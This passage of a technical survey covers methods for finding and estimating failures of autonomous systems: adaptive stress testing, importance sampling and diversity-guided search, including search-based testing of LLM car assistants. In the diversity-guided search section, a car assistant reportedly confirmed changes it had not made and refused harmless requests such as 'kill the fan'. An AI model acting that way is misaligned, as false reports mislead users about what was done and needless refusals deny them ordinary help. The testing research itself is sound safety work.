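Sharifi and colleagues needed a threshold because pedestrians in CARLA move at random, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. In such a system, each condition x has a probability of failure, f(x). A failure region consists of the conditions where f(x) exceeds a chosen threshold, so its boundary depends on that threshold.

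Suppose the delay before braking in the example varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. At 16 metres per second, the car now hits a pedestrian 24 metres away in half of all runs. The chance of a collision falls to 5% at 26.6 metres and to 0.1% at 28.9 metres. Any of these distances could serve as the boundary, depending on how much risk is acceptable.

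Some of the randomness comes from the simulator and has no counterpart on the road. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (processes running at the same time) among the causes. A test is flaky if its result changes between identical runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that one-third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). Discarding a third of the tests would be risky, because a small disturbance is most likely to change the result near a boundary.

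*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the alternative of running the same test in two simulators and prioritising results on which they agree. In one earlier study, two simulators together predicted the failures of a more faithful model better than either did alone.

Repeating each test is the most direct remedy, but it takes many runs. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators, looks for boundaries by comparing success rates under nearby conditions, such as two positions of the same object. Suppose a system succeeds in nine of ten runs at one position and six of ten at the next. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 18, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs at each position and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 6 points and the difference is clear.

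MLCSHE avoids this extra work by pooling the results of neighbouring tests, but a pooled failure rate of 10% could mean that the system always fails in a small patch of the neighbourhood or that it fails one time in ten everywhere. The difference matters for repair because an operating limit can exclude a small patch and keep the conditions around it, whereas avoiding failures that occur at random would mean excluding the whole neighbourhood. Running one of the failing tests another 20 times would usually show which case it is.

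### Rules that engineers can read

A list of boundary points in 29 dimensions is hard to interpret, so Jodat and colleagues instead learned short rules that separate failing inputs from passing ones. They mainly wanted to recognise spurious failures, which arise because the test itself makes no sense. In one example, an autopilot must reach a given altitude within 500 seconds, and their method learned that it fails if the pitch control is at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot needs enough throttle to climb and must not point the nose down, so these failures reveal no fault in the autopilot.

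The method spends half its time budget on initial tests, most of them random. If passes or failures are scarce, it also runs inputs that lie between known examples of the rarer result. A surrogate model then predicts the score of each new random input. The method trains seven types of surrogate and uses the one with the lowest current error. If the surrogate is typically wrong by 2 and predicts a score of 8, the true score is probably between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the system. If the prediction is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passes and failures, so the method runs the test and retrains the surrogate. Most of the later runs therefore fall near the estimated boundary. A rule learner then turns the labelled tests into rules.

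Jodat and colleagues measured the rules on fresh random inputs, for 16 requirements. On average, the rules predicted the correct result, pass or fail, for 83% of inputs. This accuracy figure alone could mislead. If only one input in a thousand failed, a rule that always predicted "pass" would be 99.9% accurate and useless. The other two figures are more informative:

- Precision was 72%, so 28% of the inputs that the rules marked as failures actually passed.
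- Recall was 88%, so the rules missed 12% of the inputs that failed.

Learning from purely random tests gave 57% precision and 83% recall. Two methods that took all their later tests from the estimated boundary did better than random testing but worse than the surrogate method, with precision of 62% and 64%.

Recall matters more for an operating limit, because the failures a rule misses lie inside the range the limit permits. A limit based on these rules would have let through about one in eight failing inputs. The inputs were spread over the whole permitted range rather than following an operational distribution, so the share of failures missed in service could be quite different.

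Fifteen of the 16 requirements came from Lockheed Martin's benchmark of aircraft and control models, and one came from a system that manages network traffic. None concerned a learned component. Jodat and colleagues left out six of the benchmark's eleven specifications because their requirements either always or never failed in testing. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare failures.

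Experts found the rules useful. According to the handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. The other nine may point to real faults. A network engineer with over 25 years of experience accepted all seven rules for the traffic system. He said he could not have worked out one of them, a limit on the combined traffic of three priority classes, from his own knowledge and tests.

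The learner could produce that rule only because the researchers had given it sums of inputs. Conditions on single inputs can only describe boxes. In the braking example, the rule "collision if the speed is above 16 and the distance below 24" never gives a false alarm, but it covers only 46% of the collision region, whose edge is curved. Adding rules would follow the curve more closely, in smaller steps, but would make the description harder to read.

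More recent work maps the failure region with the surrogate itself. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a four-legged robot in 10 initial scenarios, used a surrogate to help choose 20 more, and plotted the surrogate's predictions across three variables. The robot failed at high speeds because it came close to the boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. This failure is arguably spurious too, since a larger test area might have prevented it.

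### Rewarding tests for being different

Boundary points and rules can map only the failure regions that the search enters. A search that has found one such region tends to stay there, because nearby inputs also score well. Diversity-guided search counteracts this by adding a separate objective that rewards difference from earlier failures.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that answer safety-related questions and to assistants that give navigation advice or control functions in a car. Two of the five systems are industrial ones from BMW. Each test starts as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant, the politeness of the request and any misheard words. A language model turns the list into a sentence, the system under test responds, and another language model helps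 score the response.

The search uses NSGA-II, with the quality of the response as one objective and the distance from an archive of earlier failures as another. The distance measures how much sentences differ in meaning, using numerical representations of the text. A new failure enters the archive only if it is far enough from those already there. The algorithm also regularly replaces the worst tests in its population with new ones. In the "greedy" version, it draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

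To compare diversity, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and clustered them by similarity. They drew samples of equal size from each method's failures and counted the share of clusters represented in each sample. The table gives averages over the language models tested. "Plain" is the same search without the diversity measures.

| System | Failures found: plain | Failures found: greedy | Failures found: random | Clusters reached: plain | Clusters reached: greedy | Clusters reached: random |
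|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

The diversity measures reduced the number of failures found by between a quarter and nearly half, but made the remaining ones more varied. Random sampling was as varied overall as the greedy version, with both reaching 78% of clusters on average across all five systems. The gain over random sampling is therefore in the number of failures, and on BMW's car-control system the counts were nearly equal (147 against 144).

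The clusters cover only failures that at least one method found, so a method can reach all of them and still miss a whole type of failure. *TESTNAV* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring searches against a known set of best test configurations. In one comparison, its diversity-preserving search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it recovered that set, while random search scored 0.510.

Similar wording also does not prove a common cause. For BMW's car-control system with GPT-5, Sorokin and colleagues showed the clusters to a BMW expert, who merged them into six types of failure. In one type, the assistant confirmed changes it had not made. In another, it refused harmless requests, apparently because a user had asked it to "kill the fan". The automatic judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 for car control but only 0.71 for navigation, so some navigation failures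 were probably false alarms.

### How much of the input space the tests cover

Dispersion measures how large a gap the tests have left in the input space. It is the distance from the most isolated point in the space to its nearest test:

dispersion = max over x of (min over i of d(x, xᵢ))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tests. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the distance d between two points is the largest difference in any single input. With two inputs, a regular grid of 10,000 tests has a dispersion of 0.005, so no condition is more than half a percent of the range away from a test. With six inputs, no arrangement of 10,000 tests can bring the dispersion below about 0.108, and reaching 0.05 would take a million tests.

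Small failure regions can fit into such gaps. In six dimensions, a cube whose sides each span a tenth of the range fills 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the space. The probability that 10,000 uniform random tests hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. A 95% chance would require about three million tests. Dispersion also does not depend on how the system behaves, so it has the same value whether or not the gaps contain failures.

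To do better, a tester has to assume something about the system, for example that the robustness score is smooth, meaning it can't change faster than some known rate. In the braking example, the score falls by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, up to the maximum speed of 20. A single test at 8 metres per second with a score of 17 therefore rules out collisions at the same distance for all speeds up to about 13.6. A Gaussian process, which testers can use to refine an estimated boundary, relies on a similar assumption.

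The maximum rate at which the score changes is hard to know, because testing can reveal a fast change but can't rule out a faster one. Where the score jumps, there is no maximum rate, and Sharifi and colleagues point out that neural networks can respond very differently to two similar inputs.

We can also assume that only a few inputs matter. If the outcome depends on two of the six, a failure region that spans a tenth of each one's range fills 1% of the space, and 300 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. But an input that has made no difference in any test so far may still matter in a region that hasn't been tested. The sun's angle, for example, may have no effect until the sun shines straight into the camera.

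Searches over many inputs depend heavily on this assumption. With 29 continuous inputs, a region that spans half the range of each input fills less than one part in 500 million of the space. MLCSHE found about 100 distinct boundary points with 1,300 simulations, so the hazards it found probably depend on only a few of its inputs. It could easily have missed a hazard that requires a particular combination of many inputs.

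## How are the likeliest failures of a system that acts over time found?

A collision-avoidance system receives new measurements every second, and each decision it makes changes the situation it faces next. A test of such a system is therefore a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors, one at each time step. The searches described so far mostly choose a whole test at once and score the finished run. Adaptive stress testing chooses the disturbances one step at a time, so it can base each one on what has already happened in the run.

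Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures because developers learn more from them than from failures that require more unusual events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester who may choose any disturbance can almost always force a failure. For example, the tester can make an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for any software to avoid the crash.

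### How the reward leads to the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing adds an adversary to the simulation, which is an algorithm that picks the disturbances. Its policy is the rule by which it picks a disturbance in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. Lee and colleagues use three kinds of reward:

- At each step, the adversary receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of how likely the disturbance xₜ is in the current state sₜ.
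- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward of zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft.

The method assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. The probability of a whole sequence x is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

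log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T) = log [p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)] = log p(x)

The step rewards therefore add up to log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the whole sequence, or its probability density if the disturbances are continuous. Since every failing run gets the same reward for failing, the one with the highest log p(x) scores best. If the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough, the best policy produces the most likely failure.

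Suppose a distance sensor makes one error per second for four seconds. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if they add up to 4 or more. Ignoring a constant that is the same for all sequences, an error of size e contributes −e²/2 to a sequence's log-probability. One error of 4 and three errors of zero give a log-probability of −8, while four errors of 1 give −2. The second sequence is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the first, and it is the most likely of all failing sequences. Structural engineers call this the "design point", the failing point nearest the origin.

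If the penalty is too small, the adversary may score higher by not causing a failure. Suppose the reward for a failure is zero and the penalty is half the amount by which the sum of the errors falls short of 4. Four errors of 0.5 have a log-probability of −0.5 and a penalty of 1, for a total of −1.5. The most likely failure scores −2, so the best policy would stop short of a failure.

### Tree search and learned policies

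Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that follows. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It follows existing branches from the root. At each node it takes the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/n). Q is the average reward collected from that point on in earlier runs through the branch, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant.
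2. If a node has few branches for its number of visits, the algorithm adds a new branch with a random disturbance. With the settings used for the aircraft tests, a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches.
3. When it reaches a new node, it completes the run with random disturbances.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

The square root in step 1 favours branches that the algorithm has seldom tried. Suppose c is 100, as in the aircraft tests, and a node has had 100 visits. One branch has an average reward of −1,500 after 40 visits, and another has −1,550 after four. The first scores −1,466 and the second −1,443, so the algorithm tries the second branch again despite its lower average.

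The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the search couldn't save a situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the adversary choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any node by replaying the seeds that led there.

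Tree search has to start again for every new encounter. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can pick disturbances in new encounters immediately, although training it may take days. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, describe earlier tests in which simulated cars approached a pedestrian crossing. In those tests, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently.

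### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X was intended to replace an older system called TCAS. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

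In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. A statistical model learned from US radar data determined how likely each manoeuvre was. The pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulations per encounter. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found them in 25 of 100 encounters. These figures are not failure probabilities, because the encounters started from positions that were likely to lead to a conflict and the adversary then made them worse. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search missed one.

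In one typical failure, the system correctly instructed the first pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and then instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, so they never gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault, which suggests that the search can find real design problems.

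In other, less realistic failures, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives instructions, which makes such blunders less likely, but the simulation left out the effect of these alerts. Such encounters are therefore rarer than the model predicts.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in two copies of the simulator and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that occurred with only one of the systems. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten highest-scoring sequences for each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences, from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22 positions. They found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures. However, sequences from the same starting position may be near-copies of each other, and the search doesn't sample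 encounters as often as they occur in service. Better evidence for ACAS X comes from 75 million simulated encounters, in which a near mid-air collision was 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018, and Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to its certification case.

### Ferries and ships

Vatle and colleagues tested an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small autonomous ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim in 2022. The system avoids other vessels only by changing speed, and it updates their positions every four seconds. The adversary steered the other vessels and added noise to the ferry's estimates of their positions.

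At first, most of the failures were vessels that rammed the ferry while it was standing still. Vatle and colleagues did not consider these faults in the ferry's system, so they redefined a failure as a collision while the ferry was moving. To count as colliding, the ferry still only had to enter a diamond-shaped zone extending at least 22.5 metres from the other vessel, which allows for the size of both vessels and a safety margin.

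In 50,000 runs, the adversary caused 4,493 failures when it could see the simulator's state and chose the disturbances directly, and 4,035 when it could only choose random seeds. The study has no comparison with random steering, so it doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

Many failures involved odd behaviour by the other vessels. In one, a vessel was heading almost due west until seven seconds before the collision, when it turned south towards the ferry. The reward probably encouraged this, because it scored each second's heading by its difference from the vessel's initial heading, regardless of the heading a second earlier. The adversary therefore lost the least reward by staying on course as long as possible and then turning sharply. Vatle and colleagues write that the results increase their confidence in the ferry, but thousands of failures of doubtful realism are weak support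 for that.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, made the other vessels move more plausibly. Their adversary controls two ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with a limit on each change of course. The reward is higher for headings that would intercept the ship under test. It also includes the log-likelihood of each change of course under a truncated normal distribution centred on zero, so abrupt changes are penalised more than small ones. However, because they rescaled and weighted this term and combined it with the one for interception, the rewards no longer add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, and the best policy may not produce the most likely failure.

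The ship under test had a deliberately simple avoidance system with a known weakness. It responded to only one ship at a time, by reducing its throttle to half and turning to starboard. Sitorus and colleagues trained three types of policy five times each and counted collisions in 100 traffic cases.

| Training method | Mean share of cases with a collision | Standard deviation between training runs | Mean training time |
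|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 66.8% | 2.2 points | 5.4 days |
| Proximal policy optimisation without memory | 65.2% | 5.0 points | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 5.4 points | 7.1 days |

Sitorus and colleagues expected memory to help because the adversary has access to only part of the simulator's state. But the difference of 1.6 points between the first two methods has a standard error of about 2.4, so it could easily be due to chance. Soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for remaining partly random, was clearly worse on average.

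The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. An adversary trained against the old version had caused collisions in 68% of cases, but caused them in only 19% with the new one. After more training with both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of cases with either one. Most of the initial fall had come from not retraining the adversary, so testers need to retrain it after a software update before they compare failure rates. Otherwise, they may overestimate how much safer the new version is.

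### A commercial truck planner

Most earlier tests of cars used simple driver models that fail often. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, which supported the work, published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. It tests a commercial truck's planner, which chooses a path using a hierarchy of rules and then refines it by numerical optimisation.

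In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. At each time step, the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A failure is a collision between the two vehicles. These artificial errors stand in for those of a real perception system, so the study provides little evidence about how a trained perception network would fail.

The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. In metres, the standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and about 22 centimetres across it.

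The researchers compared random sampling with two guided methods, the first of which was adaptive stress testing, trained with soft actor-critic. If a run ended without a collision, the adversary lost 5,000 points, plus another 1,000 for each metre of the smallest distance to another vehicle.

The second was diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples, and it can then turn pure noise into new examples that resemble the ones it was trained on. Here, each example is a whole sequence of position errors. The method works in rounds:

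1. It draws a set of error sequences, at first from the specified distribution, and simulates each one.
2. It scores each run by the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle.
3. It keeps the 30% of sequences with the smallest distances and trains the diffusion model on them.
4. It draws new sequences from the model and repeats the process, so that the runs come closer to a collision.

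Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure. Diffusion-based sampling is meant to produce a variety of failures, roughly in proportion to their probability under the specified distribution. In this study, the researchers ran only two rounds of 500 sequences each before the final evaluation.

| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
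| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collisions in evaluation | 0% | 94.6% | about 3% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | not given | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Time for training and evaluation | 26 hours | 14 hours | 17 hours |

The researchers write that both guided methods found failures "in just 300 episodes each", but this excludes the 1,000 training runs for each method. It also excludes the 4,500 runs they used to test 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, with 300 runs each. In total, adaptive stress testing used 5,800 runs, nearly three times as many as random sampling.

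Even so, the guided methods were faster. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with all 15 combinations of settings, each given 300 runs, and in 96% of runs with the default settings, so it didn't need tuning to find a failure. Diffusion-based sampling produced 33 collisions in 17 hours, including training, while random sampling produced none in 26 hours.

The failure rate is less clear. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision probability below about 0.15% for this scenario and these errors. That is far lower than the 40.1% for the simple driver model that the researchers tested for comparison. But if one run in 1,000 ended in a collision, 2,000 random runs would still have a 14% chance of finding none. Estimating the probability from the guided methods' collision rates would require importance-sampling weights, which correct for the way each method chose its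 error sequences.

### Were these the most likely failures?

Adaptive stress testing did not find the most likely failure here, although that is its aim. The average log-probability of its evaluation runs is about 1,380 lower than that of the collisions found by diffusion-based sampling, a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. Both log-probabilities are summed only up to the collision, so differences in run length could explain part of the gap. Even so, the most likely failure would have to be at least as likely as every collision that diffusion-based sampling found.

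The errors also show that the policy was far from the best one. To cause a collision, the adversary had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, yet it often shifted the position to the right first, which served no purpose. The researchers attribute this to the attempt to maximise log-probability and reward. But an error of zero always has the highest probability, so the policy would have received a higher reward by adding no error at those moments.

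The size of the penalty may be one reason. When the researchers raised its fixed part from 1,000 to 10,000 while testing settings, the share of collisions rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. With a large penalty, the adversary gains far more by making a collision certain than by making its errors plausible.

The collisions found by diffusion-based sampling involved errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs, but such collisions can still be rare. Similarly, 100 heads in a row is as likely as any other particular series of 100 fair coin tosses, but nearly all series contain close to 50 heads.

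All these probabilities depend on an error model that the researchers specified rather than measured. They treat it as an upper limit on sensor error and argue that a truck whose sensors meet this specification should be at least as safe as in the simulation. That doesn't follow if real errors persist over time. The model treats errors at successive steps as independent, so the chance that 20 in a row exceed one standard deviation to the left is about 10⁻¹⁶. A misaligned camera could easily produce such a series while its errors stayed within the specified size.

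The planner may also not have been at fault in some of the collisions. The researchers calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found in the evaluation. Four would have required more than the truck's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, so the researchers classed these as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding at their current speeds.

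This way of assigning blame may attribute too few collisions to the planner, because late braking can make an avoidable collision unavoidable. Suppose a truck is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 20 metres ahead. It can avoid a collision by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If it waits 1.4 seconds, the gap shrinks to 6 metres and it must brake at 8.3 metres per second squared. An engineer would have to check when the truck could first have recognised the danger. The study does not report this for the collisions found by adaptive stress testing, so it is unclear how many the truck could have avoided.

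### Grouping the collisions

An engineer can't tell what to repair from a list of several hundred error sequences, so the researchers used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in 300 collisions caused by the trained adversary. This method describes each sequence as the average sequence plus different amounts of a few basic patterns, the principal components. The first component accounts for as much of the variation between sequences as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

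They then used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the results into three groups, and converted each group back into a typical error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". The truck collided every time they replayed these sequences, both in the same scenario and in similar ones. Engineers could therefore use the three short sequences to check whether a repair works.

The groups may not correspond to three different faults, because k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests and the first three components explained only 40% of the variation. Replaying random errors of the same size would show whether the truck collides because of the errors' pattern or just their size.

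The researchers also concluded that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, because the former varied more between collisions. But principal components measure variation, and an error that every collision requires may hardly vary. The researchers themselves consider the shift to the left necessary. The specified distribution also allows much larger errors along the road, which by itself would make them vary more.

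### When the adversary repeats itself

Mode collapse means that a trained adversary keeps producing variations of one failure. Once its policy has found a pattern that reliably causes a collision, different actions usually earn less reward, so training makes its choices more and more alike. A collision rate of 94.6% may therefore reflect the same collision repeated hundreds of times. The trained adversary also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres nearer or farther away. This shows that the failure isn't limited to one exact distance, but it doesn't show that the adversary can find other kinds of failure.

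Soft actor-critic's reward for randomness did not prevent mode collapse in the truck study. The researchers suggest changing the scale of the errors during training but did not try it. They also mention earlier work that added a reward for finding failures different from previous ones, an approach similar to the diversity-guided searches described above.

Other studies varied the starting conditions. Lee and colleagues ran a separate search for each aircraft encounter, and Sitorus and colleagues drew one of 100 traffic cases at random for each training run. Using several training methods can also help. In one ship case, the ship under test was much faster than the other two, and both forms of proximal policy optimisation failed to cause a collision. Soft actor-critic caused one with a wide approach and a sharp turn, although it had the lowest success rate overall.

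Diffusion-based sampling should suffer less from mode collapse, because it learns a whole distribution of failures. The truck researchers report that it found more diverse failures than adaptive stress testing, but they applied principal component analysis only to the results of adaptive stress testing. The evaluation also had only nine collisions, so there was little diversity to measure.

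## How does adaptive sampling estimate a very small failure probability?

Briand's braking study showed that the share of guided tests that fail is not a failure probability. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises driving studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates are statistically valid. Adaptive sampling also concentrates tests where failures are common, but it records how likely it was to choose each test and uses this to correct the estimate.

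### Weighting each failure

In importance sampling, the tester draws tests from a proposal distribution, q(x), instead of the operational distribution, p(x). If the proposal makes a condition 20 times as common as it is in service, each failure under that condition counts as one-twentieth of a failure.

The correction follows from rewriting the failure probability p. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it passes. Then

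p = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The last integral is the average of I(x)p(x)/q(x) over tests drawn from q. To estimate it, the tester draws n tests from q, adds up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failing tests, and divides the sum by n.

Suppose a distance sensor makes one error per run, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if the error is 3.72 or more, which has a probability of one in 10,000. Estimating this probability to a relative error of 30% with plain Monte Carlo takes about 111,000 runs (1/(0.0001 × 0.3²)).

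The tester instead draws errors from a normal distribution with the same spread but a mean of 3.72, so about half the runs fail. The weight of an error x is now e^(6.92 − 3.72x). In four runs with errors of 2.9, 3.5, 4 and 5, the first two would pass and the last two would fail, with weights of 0.00035 and 0.000008. The average over all four runs, counting passes as zero, is 0.00009, which happens to be close to the true value. Reaching a relative error of 30% with this proposal takes only about 47 runs.

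The ideal proposal is the operational distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/p

In the example, the ideal proposal is the part of the normal curve above 3.72, scaled up 10,000 times so that the area under it is 1. Every draw from it fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the exact answer. We cannot use it directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but a good proposal should resemble it.

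The proposal q(x) must be above zero wherever the system can fail in service. Otherwise the average leaves out some failures, and the estimate stays too low however many tests the tester runs. The proposal also shouldn't approach zero much faster than p(x). If the tester in the example narrows the proposal to a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights grow so quickly with the size of the error that the estimate has infinite variance.

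Good proposals are harder to find when a test has many inputs. Suppose the example has another 29 normally distributed inputs that have no effect on the outcome, and the proposal shifts each one by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the average squared weight by 1.28, and all 29 together multiply it by about 1,400, so the tester needs more than a thousand times as many runs. Simulations that unfold over time have the same problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps.

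One remedy is to let the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) does this for automated braking, replacing the perception system with a statistical model of its errors. The learned proposal produced a high share of failures, and these were also fairly likely under the error model. A policy from adaptive stress testing can also serve as a proposal if the tester can calculate the policy's probability of choosing each disturbance.

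The gains are much smaller on full driving systems than in the invented example, where the failure region is known. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reports that adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo on a motorway scenario.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by moving towards the failures in rounds. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any mean, and then repeats these steps:

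1. Draw tests from the current proposal and simulate them. In the first round, the proposal is the operational distribution.
2. Keep the 10% of tests with the lowest robustness scores. If more than 10% fail, keep all the failures instead.
3. Weight each of these tests by p(x)/q(x) and fit a new member of the family to them.

Once the fit includes only failures, the tester draws a fresh set of tests from the final proposal and uses it for the estimate.

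In the sensor example, with large samples and a fixed standard deviation of 1, the tester keeps errors above 1.28 in the first round. Their average, 1.76, becomes the new mean of the proposal. In the second round, the tester keeps errors above 3.04, and their weighted average, 3.32, becomes the next mean. About a third of the errors in the third round cause a failure, so the tester keeps all the errors that do, and the mean moves to 3.96. Three rounds of 1,000 runs would be enough to find a good proposal, although the operational distribution produces only one failure in 10,000 runs.

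The weights in step 3 make the fit reflect the operational distribution. Without them, the mean would move to 4.45, beyond the errors that cause most failures in service. The method is named after cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, because it picks the member of the family with the lowest cross-entropy relative to the ideal proposal.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* points out that the method is efficient only if the family of distributions is flexible enough to cover all the important failure regions and the rounds find them. A single normal distribution has one peak, so it will usually settle on one region.

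### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't need a family of proposals. It treats a rare failure as the last of several nested events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. With four events, F₁ to F₄, where F₄ is the failure itself, the failure probability is

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F₄ | F₃)

If each of these four probabilities is 0.1, their product is 0.0001. A tester can estimate a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, but 1,000 plain runs would probably contain no failure.

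Each event means that the robustness score is below some threshold, and the thresholds fall to zero. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, describes how the algorithm chooses them as it goes along. In the sensor example, it would work as follows:

1. The tester simulates 1,000 errors from the operational distribution. The 100 with the lowest scores are those above about 1.28, and this becomes the first threshold.
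2. From these 100, the tester generates 900 more errors above 1.28, distributed as they would be in service. The top 100 of the 1,000 now lie above about 2.33.
3. The same procedure gives a third threshold of about 3.09.
4. The tester generates errors above 3.09 and counts how many are at least 3.72. If 87 of the 1,000 cause a failure, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.087, or 0.000087.

Each stage after the first reuses 100 earlier runs, so the total is 3,700 runs instead of 4,000. Beck and Zuev give the total as n + n(1 − p₀)(L − 1), where n is the number of runs per stage, L is the number of stages and p₀ is the conditional probability.

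### The Markov chain and its cost

The difficult step is generating more tests below a threshold. Drawing tests from the operational distribution and discarding those that aren't below the threshold would waste 99.9% of the runs in the last stage. Subset simulation instead uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each test is a random modification of the one before. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) uses the common version of this method, a modified Metropolis algorithm that accepts or rejects each proposed change.

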